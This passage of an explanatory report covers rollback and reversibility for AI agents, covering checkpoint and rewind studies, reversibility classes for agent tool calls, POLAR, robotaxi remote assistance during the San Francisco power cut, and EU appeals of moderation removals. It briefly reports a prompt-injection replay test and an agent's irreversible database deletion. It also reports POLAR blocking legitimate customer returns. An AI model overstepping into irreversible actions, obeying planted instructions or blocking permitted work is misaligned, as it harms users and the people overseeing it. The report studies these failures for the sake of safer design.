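| Restore files but not context, with a note | 65.9% |
| Restore files and context, without a note | 51.2% |
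| Restore context but not files, with a note | 43.9% |

Restoring only the context was worse than never rewinding, because the agent resumed with a memory of files that had since changed. A Claude Code user who restores only the conversation runs the same risk. Rewinding without a note also did harm, probably because the agent forgot its mistake and repeated it.

The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, where completion rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The 82 adapted tasks include many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, which may give a rewind system more chances to help. Both results come from test environments where an automatic checker alerted the agent when its work had failed. Without such a checker, an agent at a company might not know that it needed to rewind.

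Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, examine what an agent should remember after a rollback. Suppose it picks up a key, finds that the key opens a blue door, and then returns to a checkpoint from before it picked up the key. It should remember which door the key opens but not believe it still has the key. Their system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, stores reusable facts and past failures separately from the agent's current situation.

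The agent can ask for a rollback, but a reviewer running on the same language model decides whether to approve it. The reviewer also checks the agent's progress at intervals, more often when the work appears to be going badly. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the system tries to choose the latest checkpoint that is free of the problem, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.

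Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. With each of three language models, the method's average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. In the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, an agent with no recovery method succeeded 67.9% of the time. The rate was 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with lessons kept but no rollback, and 76.8% with both.

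Rolling back more often didn't help. In the same experiments, GA-Rollback, an earlier method, averaged 2.9 rollbacks per task, compared with 0.9 for the new system. It succeeded only 53.5% of the time, well below the agent that never rolled back, perhaps because it sometimes discarded sound work.

### Paying twice after a restart

Neither kind of checkpoint can reverse a payment. AgentRewind restores the files in the agent's workspace but, according to Zhuang and colleagues, can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It reads the results of steps before the chosen checkpoint from its log instead of running those steps again, so it won't repeat a payment made in them. If the payment came after the checkpoint, the restored agent may pay again, as in the refund example, unless its note records the payment.

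A crash can have the same effect. Suppose the travel agent charges $420 at 14:02:10 and its computer fails a second later, before saving the result. The latest checkpoint, from 14:02:00, shows the flight as unpaid, so the agent charges the card again when it restarts.

Better logging can't fully prevent this. If the software logs the payment only after making it, a crash in between leaves a real payment unrecorded. If it logs the payment beforehand, a crash may leave an entry for a payment that never happened. RAC marks each call as pending before running it and as completed afterwards, so after a crash an engineer could see which payment was in doubt, but only the payment service's records would show whether the money moved.

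The usual solution is to give each payment request a unique identifier, such as "trip 5120, flight payment". The payment service stores the identifier with the result. If the restarted agent sends the same request again, the service finds the stored identifier and returns the first result without charging the card.

An identifier prevents duplicate purchases only if it stays the same after the restart. The software should derive it from the order, or save it somewhere that a rollback doesn't touch, before sending the first request. If the agent generates a new identifier for each attempt, the service will treat the retry as a new purchase. The service also has to keep identifiers long enough, since a retry that arrives after the service has deleted the old one will go through as a second charge.

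Reusing an identifier for a different purchase causes the opposite error. If the agent refunds the first flight and later books another for the same trip, the second payment needs its own identifier. Otherwise the service may return the result of the first payment and leave the new flight unpaid.

Refunds need the same protection. Restate advises developers to make compensations idempotent because the software may retry them. Running an idempotent compensation twice has no more effect than running it once. Without that safeguard, a customer could receive $840 for a $420 flight if the rollback crashed partway through.

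An identifier doesn't help if the agent chooses a different airline after a rewind. The payment service will correctly treat that as a new purchase, and the customer will have two flights. To avoid this, the software has to keep its record of outside actions separate from the checkpoints and consult it before the agent resumes. The software can then cancel and refund the first flight, or tell the agent that the customer already has one.

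## Deciding in advance which actions can be undone

Before an agent acts, someone has to decide which actions it may take on its own, and one sensible basis is whether those actions can be reversed. For example, a shop's support agent may have permission to read orders, edit drafts, issue refunds and email customers. That permission isn't enough to decide whether the agent should take each action on its own, because some actions, such as sending an email, may be impossible to undo.

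In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, proposed sorting agents' tool calls into five "Reversibility Classes", each with a suggested limit on what the agent may do alone:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Committing a change in Git | Act, then notify the user |
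| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without approval |

A call with several effects takes the class of the worst one. The class also depends on the details of the call. A file editor in preview mode changes nothing, so it can have a lower class than the same editor saving a file. Waghmare and Sufi warn against lowering a class just because a command looks harmless. A database command that begins with SELECT normally reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data.

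The classes don't measure severity. A compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

An action belongs in R1 only if the earlier state can be restored exactly, which requires a complete record of that state, an actor who can already restore it without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. When PocketOS lost its database, a usable copy existed, but only Railway's staff could restore it. If a support agent shows the wrong price on a shop's website for an hour, the shop can restore the old price in seconds, but customers may already have placed orders.

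Disclosure permanently breaks the last condition. Waghmare and Sufi classify any content deliberately sent to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message, because its readers still know what it contained. Shi and DiFranzo point out that reverting a file on a programmer's computer doesn't retract a published release, and that cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data it has already copied. They recommend describing an undo by its consequences. For example, "message deleted" would become "message deleted after 40 people opened it".

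Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary email can be undone. *Revisable by Design* treats an email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* treats a mistaken notification the same way. *Reversibility Classes* treats an email to an outsider as irreversible. The better classification depends on the email's content. A second email can correct the time of a meeting, but it can do little for a patient whose test results went to a stranger. If a system gives every email the same label, "irreversible" is safer but leads to more approval requests.

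Automatic notifications also make some actions hard to classify. For example, changing a shared calendar entry may email ten people. Waghmare and Sufi classify this change by whether someone can restore the entry itself, but concede that a reviewer who counts every notification would choose a higher class.

Even reading a web page can disclose information. If an agent reads a customer's file and then opens a web address that contains her account number, whoever runs the site receives the number. So once an agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

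### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. More than half of the 203 tools outside R0 are in R4, the irreversible class.

Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible is consistent with the registry's 21.5%, because the registry counts each available tool once and Anthropic counted each use. If an agent has five tools and only the one that sends email is irreversible, 20% of its tools are irreversible. But if it reads records 80 times, edits drafts 19 times and sends one email, only 1% of its calls are. The registry also labels a tool by its broadest effect unless a rule covers a narrower use, whereas Anthropic judged individual calls. The 21.5%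 is useful for writing rules for tools, and the 0.8% for estimating how often those rules would apply.

The labels are drafts, and the only check on them so far is weak. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with AI assistance and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the registry, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. An AI had proposed 139 of the 148 ratings, which Sufi approved in batches, so Waghmare and Sufi don't present the result as independent agreement or as a measure of accuracy.

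The ratings matched 28 of 34 labels for R0 and 30 of 34 for R4, the two ends of the scale, but only one of 31 for R1. They put the other 30 R1 tools in a stricter class. R1 and R2 are rare in the registry, but the sample included every tool in both classes. If each class's match rate held for all 536 tools, overall agreement would be about 74%. The disagreement over R1 still matters more than the small number of tools suggests, because R1 allows an agent to make a change first and report it afterwards.

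MCP already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, among other hints. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes, the result differed from the class in the registry for 118 of 481 comparable tools. No combination of hints produced R2, because the hints can't indicate that an action has a remedy at a known cost.

### Did the labels reduce approval requests?

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether labels like these spare people needless approval requests. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of simulated tasks by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, and counted the points at which different rules would have required a person's approval.

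In the 1,209 harmless runs, the new gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. A simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have triggered 1,895. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under the new gate.

One likely reason is that few actions in these tasks were exactly restorable. When Waghmare and Sufi also assumed that the software saved a copy before suitable file edits, which would make those edits R1, the harmless runs had one fewer request.

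The gate performed better when somebody had planted malicious instructions in the material an agent was reading. In 29 runs, the attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The gate would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. All 11 extra cases came from treating web visits as possible disclosures. When the researchers treated the visits as ordinary reading, the gate's total fell to 18. The benefit in this test therefore came from tracking where data could go, and the five classes added little without that.

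### When a colleague has edited the file since

Restoring a file to its exact earlier state can do harm if somebody has edited it since. At 10:00, an agent changes the return period on a shop's policy page from 30 days to 14. At 10:20, a colleague adds a phone number in another paragraph. At 10:40, the manager notices the wrong return period and wants to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the version from before 10:00 would also delete the phone number.

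Restoring the copy saved before 10:00 brings back the 30 days but erases the phone number. A conditional restore first checks whether the page is still as the agent left it. Because the page has changed since then, the software doesn't restore the old copy, and the manager has to correct the page by hand.

A three-way merge compares the page as it was before the agent's edit, immediately after it, and now. The difference between the two older versions is the agent's edit, and the difference between the two newer ones is the colleague's. Because the two edits affect different paragraphs, the software can remove the agent's edit and keep the phone number.

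Waghmare and Sufi tried all three methods on four small text files, and each method behaved the same way every time:

| Method | Nobody edited the file later | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole file | Restores the original | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore only if unchanged | Restores the original | Refuses | Refuses |
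| Three-way merge | Restores the original | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one | Refuses |

If the colleague had changed "14 days" to "14 working days", the software could not determine whether she wanted 30 days or 30 working days. Refusing the undo leaves that decision to a person.

A successful merge can still leave the page wrong. Suppose the colleague had added the sentence "Post your parcel by day 14" in another paragraph. The merge would restore the 30-day period and keep a sentence that contradicts it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that line-by-line merging catches only conflicts in the text. It describes a system that tracks what each agent has read when several agents work on the same files or servers. If one agent's change affects something another has already relied on, the system notifies the second agent, which decides whether its plan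 still holds and repairs only the affected steps.

On ten workloads designed to cause such conflicts, the system came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one after another, and ran 1.4 times as fast. Agents with no coordination passed 13% of trials. The method relies on the notified agent's judgement, which was wrong in 5% of trials with a cheap model. In the example of the shop's policy page, the equivalent of notifying the agent is telling the colleague that the 14-day rule was a mistake.

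### Later changes in Git and databases

Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems when they tested six Git and SQLite tools in 16 scenarios. A common way to undo a Git commit is to move the project back by one commit. If a colleague has committed something since the agent did, this removes the colleague's commit from the project's history and leaves the agent's in place. The software can avoid this by first checking that the agent's commit is still the latest.

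The same undo also failed when no colleague was involved. If the project was partway through merging two lines of work, moving back restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. The registry's R1 label for committing therefore needs an exception.

In SQLite, a small database program, an agent can create a table and then delete it. This returns the database to its earlier state, except that a table that numbers its rows automatically leaves an empty internal table behind. But if someone else adds a row to the new table before the agent deletes it, that row is lost too. The database then looks as it did before the agent acted, so a test that compares only the starting and final states would count the recovery as a success.

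The tool for changing existing rows is labelled R4 because each change becomes final before the tool reports back, so a later rollback command has nothing to cancel. Waghmare and Sufi could still reverse its changes when they had saved the old values. For example, if an agent has raised a mug's price from $18 to $20, the reversing command can be "set the price to $18 if it is still $20". In the tests, such commands restored the right row without affecting later changes to other rows, and did nothing if somebody had since changed the same row.

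All these tests used small, specially prepared files and databases, and each edit finished before the next began. They don't show what happens if a colleague saves a change between the check and the restoration.

### Finding a way back before approval

The person approving an action can learn from its class roughly how hard it would be to reverse, but not what the reversal would involve. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, October 2026) proposes working out the recovery steps before the agent acts. Someone first writes down what reverses each tool's effects, under what conditions and at what cost. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches these entries for a way to undo it and checks that against the current records, without using a language model.

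Each recovery step receives a score from 0 to 1. For an exact reversal, this is the entry's author's confidence in it. If a reversal works only under a condition that doesn't currently hold, the score is 0. For compensation, it is:

**step score = confidence × (1 − loss)**

Using up something irreplaceable or sending something outside the system also scores 0. The whole sequence takes the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose an airline agent tries to change a flight, and changing it back would lose 10% of the fare. With a confidence of 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so POLAR allows the change. If the loss were 20%, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would block it. If the sequence also included emailing the customer a voucher, its score would be 0.

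Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six models in three fields. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations, with the clearest gains for four of the models on airline tasks. In retail, it often lowered scores, and the average for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR frequently blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request. Its list of outside effects that score 0 includes transferring a customer to a human agent, so a strict veto could prevent the AI agent from getting help.

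The airline gains may also have little to do with the search for recovery steps. Kang and colleagues tested a version that accepted only exact reversals by another tool as recovery steps. None of the airline tools has such a reversal, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it raised the task score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. They acknowledge that the tests show no clear benefit over simply refusing. POLAR also never tries out its recovery steps, so a high score doesn't prove that they would work.

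POLAR's output may still help the person who has to approve a call, because "Rebook the old flight, $40 fee, new reservation number" is easier to judge than "R2". Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the two approaches could be combined, but nobody has tested this.

### Scoring a whole task

A manager may want to know how reversible a job is before giving it to an agent at all. *Revisable by Design*, a theoretical paper from April 2026, proposes a "reversibility ratio", written ρ:

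**ρ = tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse ÷ all tools available for the task**

For example, an agent organising a company dinner might have eight tools. Two let it search for venues and edit a draft guest list. The other six let it send a proposal, send invitations, book the venue, order the food, pay the deposit and pay the balance. The ratio is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.

In one of the paper's simulated runs, also with a ratio of 0.25, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent its proposal. The agent kept eight steps of searching and drafting, compensated for the proposal and replanned the rest. The paper argues that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, better planning cannot avoid the work of compensating for it. Task designers can reduce this work, for instance by adding a cancellation tool or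 leaving payments until last.

The tests only roughly support the idea. On a scale of 1 to 5, the agent's revised work averaged 3.70 for quality when every tool was harmless or exactly reversible. The average fell to 3.06 when 75% of the tools were, and to 2.84 at 50%, then rose slightly to 2.92 at 25%.

Like the registry's percentages, the ratio counts tools rather than calls. The paper claims that an agent taking n steps should expect at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs, or 75 in 100 steps at a ratio of 0.25. This holds only if the agent uses the average costly tool at least as often as the average harmless one. In the dinner run, only one of the first nine steps was costly. The ratio is therefore more useful for identifying jobs that involve risky tools than for predicting how often the agent will use them.

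### Labels that depend on the deployment

The same action can be reversible on one system and permanent on another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Drafts in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three browsers, but a page that saved its text locally after every change recovered it each time. The registry gives closing a tab a single label, R3, for all these cases. Reversibility can also vary within one hosting service. Railway delayed deletions made on its website but not the one made by PocketOS's agent.

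Waghmare and Sufi treat any unknown action as R4. An operator who knows that an action is reversible on a particular system can lower its class by recording a reason. If the lower class depends on a saved copy, the software must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. Otherwise, the stricter class applies. Operators cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

The strict default handles missing labels well, but it can't correct wrong ones. Committing to Git has an R1 label, so the gate wouldn't require approval for a commit during an unfinished merge, when the usual undo fails. The strict default also adds to approval fatigue, because people have to approve harmless lookups if every newly installed tool counts as R4.

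Testing the recovery under varied conditions can expose wrong labels. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that modify their own settings and tools. The software makes and reverses each change from many simulated starting points, and accepts the change only if the reversal succeeds at least 19 times out of 20 in each of two sets of hidden tests. Varying the starting point matters even for simple settings. If an agent sets a time limit to 60 seconds, the undo has to restore the previous limit, such as 30 seconds, or delete the setting if there was no limit before.

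A model proposed 600 changes, of which 281 passed and 197 improved the agent but failed the recovery test. A separate solver with information the model lacked could reverse only 48 of those 197 with the original recovery commands, but 191 with a larger set. Most of the failures were therefore due to missing recovery commands rather than permanent effects.

A company could run a smaller version of this test on the tools its agent uses most. It could let the agent make a change on a copy of its system, have an employee edit something nearby, and then run the undo. The "reversible" label is sound for that situation only if the undo removes the agent's change and leaves the employee's edit in place.

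## Robotaxis that call for remote help

A robotaxi's wrong turn can't be undone like a change to a file, so people have to correct the car's driving before it moves. If nobody can, the car has to stop somewhere safe. Companies that run driverless cars therefore employ remote assistants in operations centres, who respond when a car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure.

The main US example is Waymo, a division of Alphabet. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Each week, the cars drove more than four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides.

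That month, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistance to seven companies and later published their replies. One of the companies, the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likens a car's request for remote help to phoning a friend. In its letter to Markey, the company explained that a car sends a request when more context might help, even if it could confidently continue alone. Software passes the request to an available assistant with the right training. The task may be as simple as checking whether the car is clean or as complex as suggesting a path around an obstacle. After replying, the assistant returns to a pool to wait for the next request, so nobody watches one car for its whole journey.

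At Zoox, another robotaxi company, assistants can see and hear what the car detects and see its planned next action. Motional's assistants have access only to the outside cameras and sensors.

The car keeps control of the steering and brakes and can reject a remote assistant's suggestion. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests for help themselves before an assistant answers.

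Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. As a last resort, they can drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph, but they can take over only when its speed is 2 mph or less. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety, thinks the industry understates what remote helpers do. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and the person are safe together.

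Remote assistance needs a default for when nobody answers. If a Waymo, Motional or Nuro car loses its connection, it looks for a safe place to stop. An Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if it gets no reply for any reason, including a slow answer. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, that a car with a question at a dark traffic light waited there until an assistant dealt with it. A car with a working connection could therefore be left standing at an intersection because every assistant was busy.

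### Seventy assistants, and an unknown number of requests

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their vehicles receive remote help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said only that requests per mile had fallen materially over time, a claim outsiders cannot check.

Waymo also keeps its ratio of assistants to cars confidential, but its published totals work out to about 43 cars per assistant. The actual load is lighter because some cars are always parked or charging.

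The same totals give little indication of how often cars request help. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds and the 70 assistants are busy half the time, they answer 4,200 requests an hour, or one for every six miles driven. If they are busy 5% of the time, they answer one for every 57 miles. Both rates are compatible with what Waymo has published, and neither includes requests that cars resolve before an assistant replies.

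Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Without the totals, these shares don't show how much less help its cars need.

Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service, was more open. In November 2023, it said its cars received remote help about every four to five miles and it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Those numbers describe older technology and can't be used to estimate Waymo's current rate.

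Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", but it gives no worst case. Sending data one way typically takes 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the longer delay a risk, citing research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. An extra tenth of a second matters much less when the car is still driving itself. It is also short compared with the time an assistant needs to look at the scene, and less dangerous than having no assistant free to respond.

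Markey's office has announced legislation that would set standards for remote assistance and require companies to report on it.

### Disengagements, requests and stoppages

California has for years published data on disengagements, which readers can easily mistake for the missing statistic. Companies that test autonomous cars there report a disengagement when a test driver takes over for safety or the system detects a fault and gives up control. The reports leave out cars that carry paying passengers under a deployment permit. The CPUC separately collects data on "stoppage events" in commercial service.

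| Measure | What counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | A test driver takes control, or the system gives it up | Cars in commercial driverless service |
| Remote request | A car asks a person for information or advice | Mistakes the car doesn't detect |
| Stoppage event | A stop of at least two minutes from which the car can't proceed without outside help | Requests that assistants answer sooner |
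| Manual retrieval | Someone moves the car on site | Stops that end with the car driving on |

If a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is about to pass too close to a cyclist, that is a disengagement without a request for help, because the car didn't detect a problem. If a driverless car stops at a traffic light that is out and requests remote guidance on whether to cross, it hasn't disengaged, because it never gives up control. A company could also reduce requests by programming its cars to be less cautious, even if they then made more mistakes.

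Waymo argues that without an expert review of each stoppage event, it is not always certain that the car needed the help it received.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. According to Fortune (2025), videos on social media showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them.

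In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, Waymo blamed a surge of requests. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

The post didn't include the number of stalled cars, and Waymo at first withheld it from the CPUC as well. At a hearing in January, its representative said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

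The city published its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Some traffic lights fail. Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its facilities have lost power. Emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
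| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests greatly exceed their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about autonomous cars |

The timing mostly supports Waymo's explanation, since the worst trouble followed the surge. But the blocked fire engines and the first hotline calls came two or three hours earlier, so the backlog can't explain everything. Nobody outside the company has seen how many requests arrived, how long they waited or how many assistants were working. An article from Stanford CIS suggested other causes, including lost wireless connections and cars that rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo's account makes a general loss of connection unlikely, but it doesn't rule out rejected advice as the cause of some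 of the stops.

The 1,593 stops averaged nearly two per car, so KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) overstates the number of cars when it describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, and said its staff had been too busy to record everything. It identified 42 incidents involving autonomous cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

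Emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo's staff. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city had trouble reaching Waymo in June 2025 as well, when five calls got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. A state law that took effect on July 1, 2026, requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

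### How a queue gets out of hand

A simple calculation can show how a remote assistance service that normally copes well can fail within minutes. The numbers are illustrative and aren't Waymo's. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis and each requests help once every 80 minutes, so 10 requests arrive per minute. Ten assistants who need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 a minute, so they are busy half the time. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will arrive in only about one minute in 600, and the assistants will soon catch up.

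In a power cut, the cars no longer ask independently, because they all face the same problem. Suppose each moving car now asks once every 25 minutes. Requests rise to 32 a minute, 12 more than the assistants can answer. The queue grows more slowly as it gets longer, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. If W cars are waiting, the change is:

**growth of the queue per minute = (800 − W) ÷ 25 − 20**

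| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | About 210 | 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | About 270 | 14 minutes |
| Eventually | 300 | 15 minutes |

The queue stops growing at 300 only because so many cars are stopped. Requests have roughly tripled, but the wait has gone from almost nothing to 15 minutes.

To stop a queue from forming in this example, the company would need at least 16 assistants instead of 10. It could also take 300 cars off the road, or let cars cross more dark signals unaided, so that each car requested help only once every 40 minutes. Each of these changes would only just match capacity to requests, so it would not shrink a queue that had already formed. The company would have to act in the first few minutes, before there was time to bring in more staff. Zoox says it monitors how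 busy its assistants are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available or calls in more staff.

Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged. Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, said the company hadn't cancelled trips at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The suspension couldn't clear the streets immediately, since a car returning to the depot might have to cross more dark intersections and request more help. This may be why the city's reports peaked after service had ended. Koopman told Fortune that the stall was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

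### Fewer questions from the cars

Waymo has since focused on reducing requests for remote help. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a power cut. Waymo's Chinmay Jain says that cars in a marked region no longer need to request help at dark lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

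That should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and has not published how often assistants told a car to wait. Little safety is lost if they almost always approved the crossing, but if they often prevented an unsafe one, the cars now have to detect those dangers themselves.

Waymo also says it has improved staffing for major incidents. At a city hearing in March, Cooper couldn't say how many people the company had added. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Traffic broke down again on July 4, 2026, and San Francisco's mayor called for tighter state rules, according to KQED. That breakdown may have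 had a different cause, so it isn't a clear test of the changes Waymo made after the power cut.

### The school-bus recall

A company can correct every robotaxi in its fleet by updating the software they share. US manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and fix them free of charge. If a software update can fix the defect, the company can carry out the recall without bringing the cars to a garage.

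In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. This is illegal because children may be crossing the road. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December that covered just over 3,000 vehicles. The district reported more illegal passes after the update, so changing the software on every car had not solved the problem.

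The National Transportation Safety Board found that, in January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the case as a reason to doubt robotaxi companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice.

That assurance is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. But if it requests help because it can't determine whether a bus is letting children on or off, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. A safer rule for school buses would require a second confirmation before the car moves, since wrongly passing a bus could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily would delay the passenger by only a minute.

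A fault shared across a fleet can recur in thousands of cars until the company finds it. Releasing updates in stages limits that risk, and engineers can roll back a bad update, but a rollback can't undo an illegal pass of a school bus or the danger to the children beside it.

### Where a car stops

Stopping is the closest thing a robotaxi has to undo, because it limits the harm from a mistake and gives people time to intervene. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition. But a car stopped in the wrong place can still do harm. During the San Francisco power cut, a stopped Waymo car held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. On March 1, 2026, another blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) presents the incident as evidence of the limits of remote supervision.

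When a robotaxi has to be moved, firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone, according to SFMTA. If remote staff can't move the car, they may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that Waymo and the city agree this happens too often.

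The city would rather keep the cars away in the first place. Its dispatchers already send companies "avoid the area" messages, and its fire and emergency departments want Waymo's software to act on them directly. Cooper wouldn't commit to this at the March hearing. On the evening of the power cut, dispatchers sent two of these messages about a fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. A Waymo car blocked one of the fire crews anyway, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold trying to get it moved.

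## Removed posts and accounts restored on appeal

A social media platform that has kept a copy of a removed post can restore it with one change to a database. Judging whether the original decision was wrong is harder, and large platforms have to do it millions of times a year.

In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and similar items in the EU, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Software made 81% of those removals. Some of this software uses AI to classify material it hasn't seen before. The rest follows simpler rules, such as limiting how fast an account can post or removing copies of pictures Meta has already banned.

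### From detection to restoration

Suppose a history teacher posts a photograph of a 1930s fascist rally on Monday to advertise a public talk on Thursday. Matching software finds that the picture is nearly identical to one on a list of extremist material and removes the post within seconds. The platform notifies her, she appeals, and a reviewer who reads the caption restores the post.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates each of these steps in the EU:

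| Step | What the Act requires | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports illegal material | The platform offers an easy way to report it and tells the person what it decided | 16 |
| The platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account | The user gets a statement of reasons, which includes the rule applied, any use of software and how to contest the decision | 17 |
| The user complains | The platform accepts complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff supervise the decisions, which can't rest solely on automated means | 20 |
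| The user goes to an outside dispute body | The platform cooperates in good faith, but the body can't impose a solution | 21 |
| The platform reports on its work | It publishes complaints, reversals and error rates for its software. The largest platforms break the error rates down by language | 15, 24, 42 |

These duties also apply when a platform enforces only its own rules. Such cases made up 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

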